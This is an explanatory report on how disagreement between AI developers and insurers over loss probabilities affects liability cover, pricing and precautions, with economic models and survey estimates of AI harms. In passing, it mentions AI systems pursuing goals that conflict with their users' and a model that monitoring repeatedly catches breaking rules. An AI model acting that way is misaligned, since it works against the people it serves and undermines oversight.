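# How Disagreement Between AI Developers and Insurers Shapes Liability Insurance

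## How liability insurance works

Liability insurance pays what a person or company owes for harming others, and it pays the lawyers who contest the claim. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers buy it, as do companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. To set a price, an insurer must estimate how often the harm will happen and how much it will cost. For car accidents, insurers can base that estimate on millions of past claims. For AI, they have few past claims, and those quickly become outdated. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that the length of task an AI system can finish without help doubles roughly every four months, and they expect models based on past losses to lag behind. Developers, insurers and regulators therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements differ. This disagreement affects whether a developer buys cover,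 at what price, and how much it spends on preventing harm.

### What the insurer promises

The most widely used liability policy in the United States is CG 00 01, a standard form for businesses. *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020), a training course from the insurer Argo Group, reproduces its wording. The insurer promises to pay "those sums that the insured becomes legally obligated to pay as damages" for bodily injury or property damage, and to defend the insured against lawsuits that seek such damages. The promise to defend is broader. In *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's of London v. Superior Court*, Justice Mosk of the California Supreme Court explained that an insurer must defend when a plaintiff alleges harm that the policy covers, and must pay when the plaintiff proves it. An insurer can therefore spend a great deal defending a customer who turns out to owe nothing.

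Insurance of one's own property is simpler than liability insurance. A fire policy involves only the insurer and the policyholder, and the loss can be measured by what it costs to rebuild the burned warehouse. Insurers call this first-party cover. Liability insurance is third-party cover, because a claim begins with harm to someone outside the contract, and its size depends on a court's award or a settlement. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, can cause either kind of loss. The loss is first-party if the agent deletes its owner's customer records, and third-party if it deletes a client's records and the client sues. For third-party cover, the insurer has to estimate both whether the harm will happen and whether the law would make the insured pay for it.

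A *limit* is the most the insurer will pay. Argo Group's sample policy has a limit of $1 million for any one occurrence and $2 million for most of a year's claims combined. The limit stays the same however many people sue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, in which the insurer still pays no more than its $5 million limit for a single claim. Very large companies combine several policies to get more coverage. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that any of them can assemble at most about $20 billion.

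An *exclusion* is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from the cover. Some exclusions in the standard form remove losses that other policies insure, such as car accidents and injuries to employees. Others remove losses that insurers consider uninsurable or an ordinary business risk, such as war, intentional injury and the cost of recalling one's own product. Insurers have recently begun to add exclusions for AI. Even without an AI exclusion, the form's accident cover is limited to bodily injury and property damage, and much of the harm software causes is purely financial. AI developers therefore also buy cyber insurance and technology errors and omissions insurance, the latter of which can pay when a faulty product or wrong information costs a client money.

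### What goes into the price

The *premium* is the price of the policy. Suppose a company faces a 1% chance of a $60 million court judgment over the coming year. Its *expected loss* is the probability times the size of the loss, or $600,000. An insurer that collected this amount from each of a great many such companies would, on average, take in just enough to pay the claims. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators, calls this amount the "pure premium" in its *Glossary of Insurance Terms*.

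An insurer must charge more than the pure premium because it has to pay staff, commissions and taxes. It must also hold capital in case claims are unusually high, and investors expect a return on that capital. The part of the premium above expected claims is called the *loading*. With a loading of 30% of expected claims, the company in the example pays $780,000, of which $180,000 is loading.

The insured usually keeps part of the risk. A *deductible* is the amount of a loss the insured pays before the insurer pays anything. *Retention* is the broader term for any part of a loss the insured bears itself, whether through a deductible or by not insuring. Large companies often organise their retention through a *captive*, an insurance company that they own. According to NAIC's *Captive Insurance Companies*, about 90% of Fortune 500 companies have one, and the number worldwide has grown from roughly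 1,000 in 1980 to about 8,000. A captive collects premiums and holds reserves like any insurer, but the money at risk is still its parent company's. A *mutual* is an insurer owned by its policyholders, so they share one another's losses.

Insurers also buy insurance, called *reinsurance*. Under a typical contract, the insurer pays claims up to a fixed amount and the reinsurer pays the excess. How much cover an insurer can safely sell depends partly on what risks reinsurers will take on.

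### Why a large company buys cover

A family insures its house because one fire could ruin it. A company with thousands of shareholders has less reason to insure, because each shareholder can own small pieces of many companies, so a loss at one of them hardly matters. Premiums also include a loading, so on average they cost more than they pay back. Main (1982), in *Business Insurance and Large, Widely-Held Corporations*, found it puzzling that such companies buy insurance at all. Yet they buy a lot of it. Commercial policies brought in 45.8% of net premiums in 2013, according to Seigfreid's *Synopsis Mayers and Smith*, which summarises the answer that the economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith gave to the puzzle in 1982.

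Firms buy liability insurance partly to avoid the costs of financial distress. A loss that threatens bankruptcy costs a firm more than the loss itself, because lawyers and administrators must be paid, customers leave, and employees want more pay to stay. Insurance makes bankruptcy less likely. Bankruptcy costs are smaller relative to the size of a large firm, so this reason to insure is stronger for a start-up than for a large company.

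Companies also buy insurance because their contracts require it. Bondholders know that managers may take more risks after borrowing, so they require insurance in the loan terms. Business customers make similar demands. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for AI developers that want enterprise clients.

Insurers also handle claims routinely and do it at lower cost than a company that is sued once in ten years. Some companies have even bought liability cover for accidents that had already happened, which makes sense as a way to hire experienced negotiators who have their own money at stake. Managers' caution is another reason companies buy insurance. A manager's salary and reputation depend on one company, and the manager cannot spread that risk as a shareholder can, so some insurance probably protects the managers who choose it more than the shareholders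 who pay for it.

These motives matter more to some firms than to others. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, as Trout points out, and few losses that an insurer would cover could threaten them. *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, an analysis of the decisions of more than 1,800 large US corporations, links a company's ability to pay its own losses to its demand for terrorism cover. A company that could bear the loss has little reason to accept a premium it thinks too high, so its own estimate of the risk counts for more in the decision.

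### Who takes part in AI

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI systems. Deployers are businesses that use those systems or build on them, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. Three developers supply the models used in more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault in one model could therefore cause losses at thousands of deployers at once, and an insurer that covers many of them would receive their claims together. Reinsurers, which insure many insurers, have the most reason to worry about this.

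Buyers usually go through a broker, who looks for cover on their behalf although the insurer pays the commission. The primary insurer issues the policy and handles the claims. It often uses standard wording, which in the United States usually comes from the Insurance Services Office, the body that drafted the general liability form CG 00 01. At Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many separate groups of investors write insurance, the Lloyd's Market Association publishes model clauses. A new clause from either body can reach a large share of the market.

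Regulators supervise both insurance contracts and insurers' finances. In the United States, this is the job of the states. Some require an insurer to get its prices and wording approved before it sells a policy, and state law sets the minimum capital an insurer must hold. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises insurers' capital. Legislators and courts write the liability rules that create the need for liability insurance, since a company that never has to pay for harm to others needs no cover for it.

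### Two liability rules

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) divides accident law into two basic rules. Under *strict liability*, which applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, the injurer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under *negligence*, the ordinary rule for accidents, the injurer pays only if it took less care than courts require.

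Harm from AI can fall under either negligence or strict liability. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) explain that negligence covers careless conduct, while US products liability, which is strict, covers harm from defective products. They expect liability to fall mostly on developers and providers when a system fails at its task or pursues goals that conflict with its user's. They expect people who misuse a system to be liable for the harm, though some, such as terrorists, could pay very little of the damages.

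Doctors work under a negligence rule, and Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that they typically carry almost complete liability cover. In the simplest theory, nobody needs liability insurance under such a rule because, as Shavell explains, a company takes exactly the care the courts require and then never has to pay. Danzon's explanation for doctors' cover is that courts make errors about what counts as negligent, so even a careful doctor wants insurance against a wrong verdict and someone to pay for the defence. The makers of a new technology have, if anything, a harder time guessing what standard a court will apply.

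### When buyer and insurer agree on the probability

The textbook account of insurance begins with a risk-averse buyer, one who would rather lose a known sum than face a gamble with the same average cost. A company with the motives described above behaves roughly like that. Princeton University's *Demand for Insurance* (2009), a set of lecture notes, gives the standard model. The buyer faces a loss *L* with probability *π*. It chooses an amount of cover *I*, which the insurer pays if the loss happens, and in return it pays a premium

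*P* = (1 + *λ*) × *π* × *I*,

where *λ* is the loading as a share of expected claims.

If the loading is zero, the buyer takes full cover, because it can remove the risk at no average cost. With a moderate loading it takes partial cover, because the last dollars of cover remove little risk but carry the same loading as the first. If the loading is high enough, the buyer takes no cover. The first two results are known as Mossin's theorem. *Mossin's Theorem for Upper‐Limit Insurance Policies* (Schlesinger, 2006) extends the theorem to policies that pay in full up to a limit.

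Suppose the company that faces a 1% chance of a $60 million judgment is worth $100 million and has a common form of risk aversion, in which an extra dollar matters twice as much to a company with half the wealth.

| Loading | Cover the company chooses | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60.0 million | $600,000 |
| 30% | $36.8 million | $478,000 |
| 100% | $9.6 million | $192,000 |
| Above about 146% | None | None |

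When losses vary in size and the premium includes a loading, the company does best with a deductible. It pays each loss up to a fixed amount, and the insurer pays the rest.

If the insurer instead offers only full cover or nothing, the company would pay up to about $912,000 for full cover, and the insurer must charge at least $780,000, including its 30% loading. Any price between the two leaves both better off.

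This analysis assumes a single *π*. According to a footnote in the Princeton notes, the buyer and insurer both know this probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. They therefore agree that the expected loss is $600,000 and the remaining $180,000 of the premium is loading. For the same offer, a company that puts the chance of the judgment at 0.5% would calculate an expected loss of $300,000 and a loading of 160%, and it would buy no insurance at that price.

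## What it means to disagree about a risk

Suppose an AI developer and an insurer are discussing a policy for the coming year. Both are thinking about the same event, a court judgment or settlement that would cost the developer $1 billion. The developer puts the chance at 0.5% and the insurer at 2%, so the developer's expected loss is $5 million by its own estimate and $20 million by the insurer's.

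Both figures are *subjective probabilities*, meaning probabilities that a party assigns to an event based on its evidence and its model of the world. Because there are so few past AI claims to go on, two careful parties can reach very different figures.

A developer and an insurer *genuinely disagree* if each knows the other's estimate and still keeps its own. Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, applies this idea to people who cause accidents and their victims, and also requires that both beliefs fit the available evidence. Spinnewijn (2012), in *Insurance and Perceptions*, similarly assumes that insurance customers do not change their beliefs about the risk after seeing which contracts the insurer offers. Beliefs can differ widely even about a familiar danger. Spinnewijn cites research on Florida, where a house's location determines its hurricane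 risk but explains only a small share of the differences in people's beliefs about that risk.

### Other reasons to want different amounts of cover

A developer can turn down a policy without disagreeing with the insurer about the risk. It may have *private information*, meaning facts that one party knows and the other doesn't. For example, its 0.5% estimate may rest on internal safety tests that the insurer has never seen. If the insurer would also estimate 0.5% after seeing the results, the two do not genuinely disagree.

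An insurer that suspects a buyer has private information should treat the buyer's eagerness as a warning. The economist Stephen Morris (2009) explains in *Trade and Information* that rational people who differ only in their information will not bet against each other, because each wonders what the other knows. An insurer that has already heard the developer's reasons and rejected them learns much less from the developer's decision to buy or refuse coverage.

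Two parties can also share all the evidence and disagree about how informative it is. In one of Morris's examples, Alice sees a clue about which of two equally likely things is true. Alice believes the clue is right three quarters of the time, while Bob believes it is right two thirds of the time. Bob agrees to pay Alice $24 if she then guesses correctly, and Alice agrees to pay Bob $60 if she guesses wrong. Alice expects to gain $3 on average, and Bob expects to gain $4. A developer and an insurer could disagree in this way about safety tests that both have read.

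*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about the probability itself. An insurer might give 2% as its best estimate but think the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. *Decisions under Risk, Uncertainty and Ambiguity* quotes Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 definition, which links ambiguity to the amount, reliability and consistency of the information people have. Disagreement between two parties can therefore create ambiguity for a third. A reinsurer that is given 0.5% by the developer and 2% by the insurer has reason to doubt both. Franzoni points out that only the average estimate matters to someone who is indifferent to ambiguity, but insurers often dislike it and charge more.

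Ambiguity and disagreement may lead to the same behaviour. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, studies two people who have different initial beliefs and some private information. Each will bet on or against an event if the odds are good enough, but will refuse both bets at odds in between. Economists usually attribute such refusals to a dislike of ambiguity.

Companies also differ in how much risk they are willing to bear. A company may buy a small policy because it tolerates risk or because it is optimistic and sees little risk. Spinnewijn points out that having less cover does little harm to the risk-tolerant company, but greatly harms the optimistic one if the risk is higher than it believes.

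Finally, the same event can cost two companies different amounts. A start-up with $200 million in assets can lose at most $200 million to a $1 billion judgment. It is *judgment-proof* for the other $800 million, which it cannot pay and so has little reason to care about. Even if the start-up accepts the insurer's estimate of 2%, it expects to lose only $4 million, less than the $5 million that a rich developer expects to lose at 0.5%. A regulator would also count the $800 million that the victims never receive.

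### Can reasonable people agree to disagree?

A *prior* is the probability a person assigns before seeing particular evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they assign afterwards. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors are *common knowledge*, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

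Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they share these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

With more tosses, agreement can take several rounds. If one person sees three heads in four tosses and the other sees one head in four, they again announce 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows how many tosses the other saw. Each may therefore give more weight to their own tosses. Aumann's result implies that they keep revising and announcing their figures until the figures match.

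The proof uses the smallest event that is common knowledge between the developer and the insurer. The developer's estimate would be 0.5% whatever it had learned within that event, so its average over the whole event is 0.5%. By the same reasoning, the insurer's average over the same event is 2%. If they started from the same prior, the two averages must be equal, so the estimates cannot differ.

Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's estimate. In an example from Aumann, one person's estimate is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can still differ because the second person is unsure whether the first knows about the 1/3. Two people do have common knowledge of their estimates if they tell each other and trust each other. But in a negotiation over a premium, the developer gains by understating its risk and the insurer gains by overstating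 it, so neither should fully trust the other's figure.

The other condition is the common prior. Aumann attributes the main defence of it to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let each person have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. In a passage that Lederman quotes in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Morris also argues that people with common priors could never publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time.

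New risks provide a more specific reason to doubt the common prior. Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, imagines two traders valuing an asset that has no history. One treats every possible chance of a yearly payment as equally likely. The other follows a rule proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys in 1946, which gives more weight to the observed frequency. Both methods are reasonable, and philosophers have not agreed on which is right. If the payment were a liability loss and 48 years passed without one, the first trader would put next year's chance at 2.0% and the second at about 1.0%, even though both started at 50% and saw the same record.

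Several objections to Morris remain. Aumann thought public disagreement might count against common priors but was not conclusive, because people may suspect each other of bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may disregard unpleasant information, and a developer might well do this with evidence that its product is dangerous. Hanson (2006) argues that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Lederman shows that Aumann's theorem also requires unstated assumptions, such as that both people know the common prior and know that the other knows it. If one of these fails, people with a common prior can disagree openly. Public disagreement is therefore weaker evidence for different priors than Morris suggests. The example of the two traders does not depend on the argument from public disagreement, and the traders' position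 is close to that of anyone estimating losses from AI.

Real parties probably differ in both priors and information. *Public Disagreement* models people who differ in both ways and announce their beliefs in rounds, learning something from each announcement. Genuine disagreement is what remains when nobody has anything left to learn.

Genuine disagreement also makes people willing to bet. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman 2007) describes a result, which Morris and others proved independently, that people lack a common prior exactly when some bet exists that each expects to gain from. Suppose the insurer pays the developer $100,000 now, and the developer promises to pay the insurer $10 million if the $1 billion loss happens. The developer expects to pay out $50,000 on average and the insurer expects to receive $200,000, so both expect to gain. But this bet adds to the developer's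 risk, whereas insurance would reduce it, so the disagreement makes a sale of insurance less likely.

### Disagreement about precautions

The developer can change the probability of harm by testing its models longer or restricting what they can do, so a full description of its beliefs gives a probability for each level of precaution. Franzoni writes the probability of harm as a function *p*(*x*), where *x* is the amount of precaution. Let *p*₁(*x*) be the developer's belief and *p*₂(*x*) the insurer's.

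The developer shows *baseline optimism* if it believes harm is less likely than the insurer believes at the same level of precaution, so that *p*₁(*x*) is below *p*₂(*x*). It shows *control optimism* if it believes precautions reduce the probability of harm more than the insurer believes, so that *p*₁(*x*) falls more steeply as *x* rises. These terms come from Spinnewijn, who writes π(*e*) for the true probability that no loss occurs when the customer makes effort *e*, and π̂(*e*) for the customer's belief about it. Because π measures the chance of no loss and *p* the chance of harm, a baseline optimist has a higher π̂ but a lower *p*, while a control optimist has a steeper curve in either notation.

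Baseline and control optimism can occur together or separately. Spinnewijn gives the example of an entrepreneur who overestimates their own ability, and so overestimates both the chance of success and how much effort increases it. A driver who underestimates the danger of careless driving is a baseline optimist but a control pessimist, because they also underestimate how much harm care prevents. Similarly, a developer that considers its model harmless without safeguards has little reason to pay for them.

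Franzoni describes three patterns of disagreement. In the first, the parties agree on what precautions achieve but not on how large the risk is. In the second, they disagree about how much precaution is needed to reach safety. In the third, the potential victim thinks precautions reduce the risk by more than the injurer thinks they do. The table illustrates each pattern with invented numbers, with the insurer in the victim's place.

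| Pattern | Party | Low precaution | Present precaution | High precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect, different risk | Developer | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| | Insurer | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Different safety threshold | Developer | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| | Insurer | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Different effect of precaution | Developer | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| | Insurer | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

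The present estimates are 0.5% and 2% in every pattern of disagreement, so we cannot tell from those two figures alone how much each party values further safety work. If they differ only about the size of the risk, both value the move to high precaution at $2 million a year in avoided losses. If they differ about the threshold, the developer values the move at $1 million and the insurer at $15 million. If they differ about the effect of precaution, the insurer's figure rises to $17 million.

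A developer that is a control optimist can still be more worried than the insurer about a model without safeguards. For example, the developer might believe that its safety work cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, while the insurer believes it cut the risk only from 2.5% to 2%. Spinnewijn compares such parties by the probability each would assign to a loss after choosing its own level of effort under a given contract. By that measure, a party can be more optimistic simply because it plans to be more careful.

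### Disagreement about the courts

An AI system can cause harm without costing its developer anything. The victims may not sue, or a court may blame the business that used the system. The probability of a liability loss is therefore the probability of harm multiplied by the probability that the developer has to pay if harm occurs. Suppose the developer and the insurer both put the chance of a $1 billion harm at 4%. If the developer puts its chance of having to pay at 12.5% and the insurer puts it at 50%, their estimates of the probability of a liability loss are 0.5% and 2%. This difference comes entirely from their views of the likely legal outcome, since they agree on how likely the system is to cause the harm.

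As Franzoni notes, economists who study lawsuits have long used this kind of disagreement to explain why some cases go to trial when a settlement would save both sides the expense. Suppose each side in a $1 billion case thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. The plaintiff expects to receive $700 million, and the defendant expects to pay $300 million. A settlement can suit both only if a trial would cost them more than $400 million in total.

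If a developer and an insurer disagree about how courts would rule, a decision in a similar case might settle much of the dispute, while more safety testing would do little. The developer probably knows more about its model and the insurer more about lawsuits, so each has some reason to trust its own judgement in the area it knows better.

### Why experience settles the dispute slowly

Each year without a loss is weak evidence for the lower figure. Such a year has a probability of 99.5% if the developer is right and 98% if the insurer is right, so it favours the developer's figure by 1.015 to 1. If the years are independent, these ratios multiply, and it takes about 197 developer-years (one developer operating for one year) without a loss before the evidence favours 0.5% over 2% by 20 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would then be about 95% sure of the lower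 one.

A loss is much stronger evidence. The insurer puts its probability at 2% and the developer puts it at 0.5%, so a loss favours the insurer's figure by 4 to 1. It takes about 91 years without a loss to cancel that out.

| Developer-years | Evidence if no loss occurs | Evidence if one loss occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 to 1 for 0.5% | 3.5 to 1 for 2% |
| 50 | 2.1 to 1 for 0.5% | 1.9 to 1 for 2% |
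| 100 | 4.6 to 1 for 0.5% | 1.1 to 1 for 0.5% |
| 197 | 20 to 1 for 0.5% | 4.9 to 1 for 0.5% |

Even if the developer is right, the chance of at least one loss in 197 developer-years is about 63%. Allowing for such losses, it would take about 370 developer-years on average to reach 20 to 1. Self-driving cars pose a similar problem. Franzoni cites a 2016 study from the research organisation RAND, which estimated that the cars would have to drive billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. At the pace of the time, this could take hundreds of years.

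These calculations assume that the probability stays the same every year. Morris's two traders eventually agree because every payment comes from one unchanging process. But AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a good record with an old model is only partial evidence about the next. If each year's evidence lost half its weight with every further year, the combined record of ten developers who never had a loss would never favour the lower figure by more than about 1.4 to 1.

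The calculations also assume that developers fail independently. If they do, ten developers can supply 197 developer-years in about 20 calendar years. If their methods are so similar that all ten would fail together or not at all, each calendar year counts only once and the wait is 197 years. Simultaneous failures would also be hard to interpret, because ten losses in the same week favour the insurer's figure by about a million to 1 if they are independent but by only 4 to 1 if they have a single cause.

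More data may not settle a dispute about what the data mean. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies two people who see the same endless series of signals but are slightly unsure how the signals relate to the truth. Both learn exactly how often each signal occurs, yet they can still end up with very different beliefs. Before seeing any signals, each can be nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not. Suppose a developer's monitoring keeps catching its model breaking rules. The developer may conclude that the monitoring works, and the insurer that the model often misbehaves. More reports of the same kind would show how often the monitoring catches violations, but not which party is right. In the paper's model, agreement survives slight doubt about what the signals mean if the probability of surprising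 interpretations falls off very quickly, as in a normal distribution, but can fail if it falls off more slowly.

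## What developers, insurers and regulators say about AI risk

The estimates of 0.5% and 2% used so far are fictional, and real ones are scarce. No known survey has asked developers and insurers for the probability of the same AI loss over the same period. Researchers have polled AI scientists about their worries and insurance executives about threats to their own companies, and some employees of AI developers have posted estimates on social media. These sources give a rough idea of which side worries more about each harm, but they seldom show how much more.

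Developers seem to be the optimists about everyday harm, as many people expect of those who chose to build the technology. It is doubtful that they are also the optimists about catastrophe, since some of the highest published estimates of that risk come from people who work at the leading developers.

### Errors, copyright and harm to users

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers. Of these respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 11% of the respondents to the researcher survey named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 4% inaccurate or unreliable output. Only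 3% named a threat to human existence.

These answers are optimistic, but few came from developers. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey. Respondents completed it in mid-2024, before AI agents were widely used.

Insurers have begun to see losses from AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that one in five insurance professionals in a 2026 AI survey by the insurance broker Gallagher had a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Gallagher's *Is AI Use Putting Your Organization at Risk?* (2026) lists cyber, product, employment and professional liability as the areas where insurers expect such claims. The claim rate per client could be much lower than one in five. If each professional had 100 clients, a yearly chance of 0.22% per client would be enough for a fifth of them to see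 at least one loss.

Trout and colleagues conclude that underwriters appear to underestimate AI risk. They cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their policyholders' management of AI risk adequate, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is loose, since "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and a business with no agents has no need to govern them. Even so, the Lloyd's survey does not suggest that underwriters are pessimistic about how their policyholders manage AI risk.

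Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk altogether. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI losses, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also describes a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability because insurers cannot determine the maximum loss, estimate how often losses will occur or see what their customers do with AI. A risk that is hard to estimate can still be small, so insurers may be excluding AI losses more because they are unsure of the risk than because they believe losses are likely.

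Copyright is different because large losses have already started. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims, and the *New York Times* and a group of authors are suing OpenAI. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about how courts will rule, since nobody doubts that developers trained their models on a great deal of copyrighted text. The researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed put the use of data without consent among the three leading harms of AI, as did the public. Neither they nor insurers estimated the probability that a developer would have to pay for such use.

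The evidence on harm to users also comes mostly from lawsuits. Trout and colleagues, who include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the insurers QBE and Generali, write that the worst incidents have escalated from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. Their paper is the nearest thing to a joint statement by the two industries, though not every contributor endorses every claim in it. According to figures that CSIS cites from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Use of the technology also grew very rapidly over those years, so the risk per user may have risen much less or not at all.

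Some of the insurers' uncertainty is about the law. Anat Lior, a law professor who advises an insurer, told Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that two basic requirements of accident law are difficult to apply to AI. A court usually asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm and whether the defendant's conduct caused it, and both are hard to establish when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. If courts insist on these requirements, developers could cause a good deal of harm and pay for little of it. They would pay far more for the same harm under strict liability, which Lior recommends for now.

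### Cyberattacks and other large accidents

Insurers and AI experts seem closest to agreement about cyberattacks. In January 2026, Bean and Hall (2026), in *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results*, asked more than 100 senior people in insurance and finance which of 17 risks would have the greatest impact on their own organisation that year. Cyber events and harm from AI each got 8% of the votes. At property and casualty insurers, the companies most likely to sell AI liability cover, cyber events got 16% and AI did not make the top five. For three or more years ahead, the whole group put AI among its top two risks, and the combination of risks it feared most was AI and cyber events. Li (2026), in *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey*, reports that AI ranked first among all 350 or so respondents, who included less senior staff.

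A ranking doesn't show how likely each risk is, and an executive who thinks a large AI loss is quite likely may still rank hurricanes higher. An insurer's own AI risk also includes mistakes by the software it uses to handle claims. Reinsurers' reports don't give probabilities either. Swiss Re's *SONAR 2025* (2025) rates both liability from digital technology and insurance fraud with deepfakes as "high" in impact, but gives no likelihood for either.

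The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The FBI counted nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Much of this would be fraud against individuals and companies, and the developers whose models the criminals used are likely to be liable for only a small part of it.

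The same panel considered an accident or attack caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031. For experts, that implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031, or around 3% a year. This is one of the few estimates on a scale an insurer could use, though it covers every AI system in the world and doesn't account for whether anyone would be liable.

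Another panel was more pessimistic. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT FutureTech, the survey asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, based on how likely each level was over the next five years. The highest level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. On average, experts gave harm at that level a 21% chance from cyberattacks and weapons alone.

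That is more than the 15% that the other panel's answers imply for any AI disaster, even one that kills only 50 people. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. They reported means, which a few very high answers can raise, and each expert rated only risks in their own field.

The experts then answered again, assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The figure for cyberattacks and weapons fell from 21% to 12%, so they expected these efforts to remove a little over two fifths of the risk. This is a rare measurement of how well people expect precautions to work, which is what control optimists and control pessimists disagree about. It is rough because the experts had to imagine for themselves what the efforts would be. We found no comparable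 figures for developers or insurers.

### Extinction

In September 2026 researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two colleagues who backed the claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

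Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects estimates by company leaders, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two higher estimates from researchers. The table lists these alongside the medians from two surveys.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
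| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Up to 20% | Human extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or severe, permanent loss of human power | None given |
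| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 10% | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100, if progress is rapid by 2030 |

Few of these figures are directly comparable. Amodei's includes outcomes short of extinction, and Williams's applies only if governments and companies do nothing. People who volunteer an estimate are also likely to be more worried than colleagues who don't.

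Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The 5% is the median of 1,321 researchers, whose mean was 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares them with the audience at a Harvard event, who answered nearly the same question before it began. The audience's median was between 40% and 60%. O'Donovan and colleagues think the 2023 survey gives a distorted picture, because its organisers specialise in existential risk and asked researchers for predictions that their expertise may not help them make.

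People who study AI risk closely can still disagree widely about it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and forecasters with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. But how worried someone is can depend on the size of the harm, and superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about an accident that kills 50 people.

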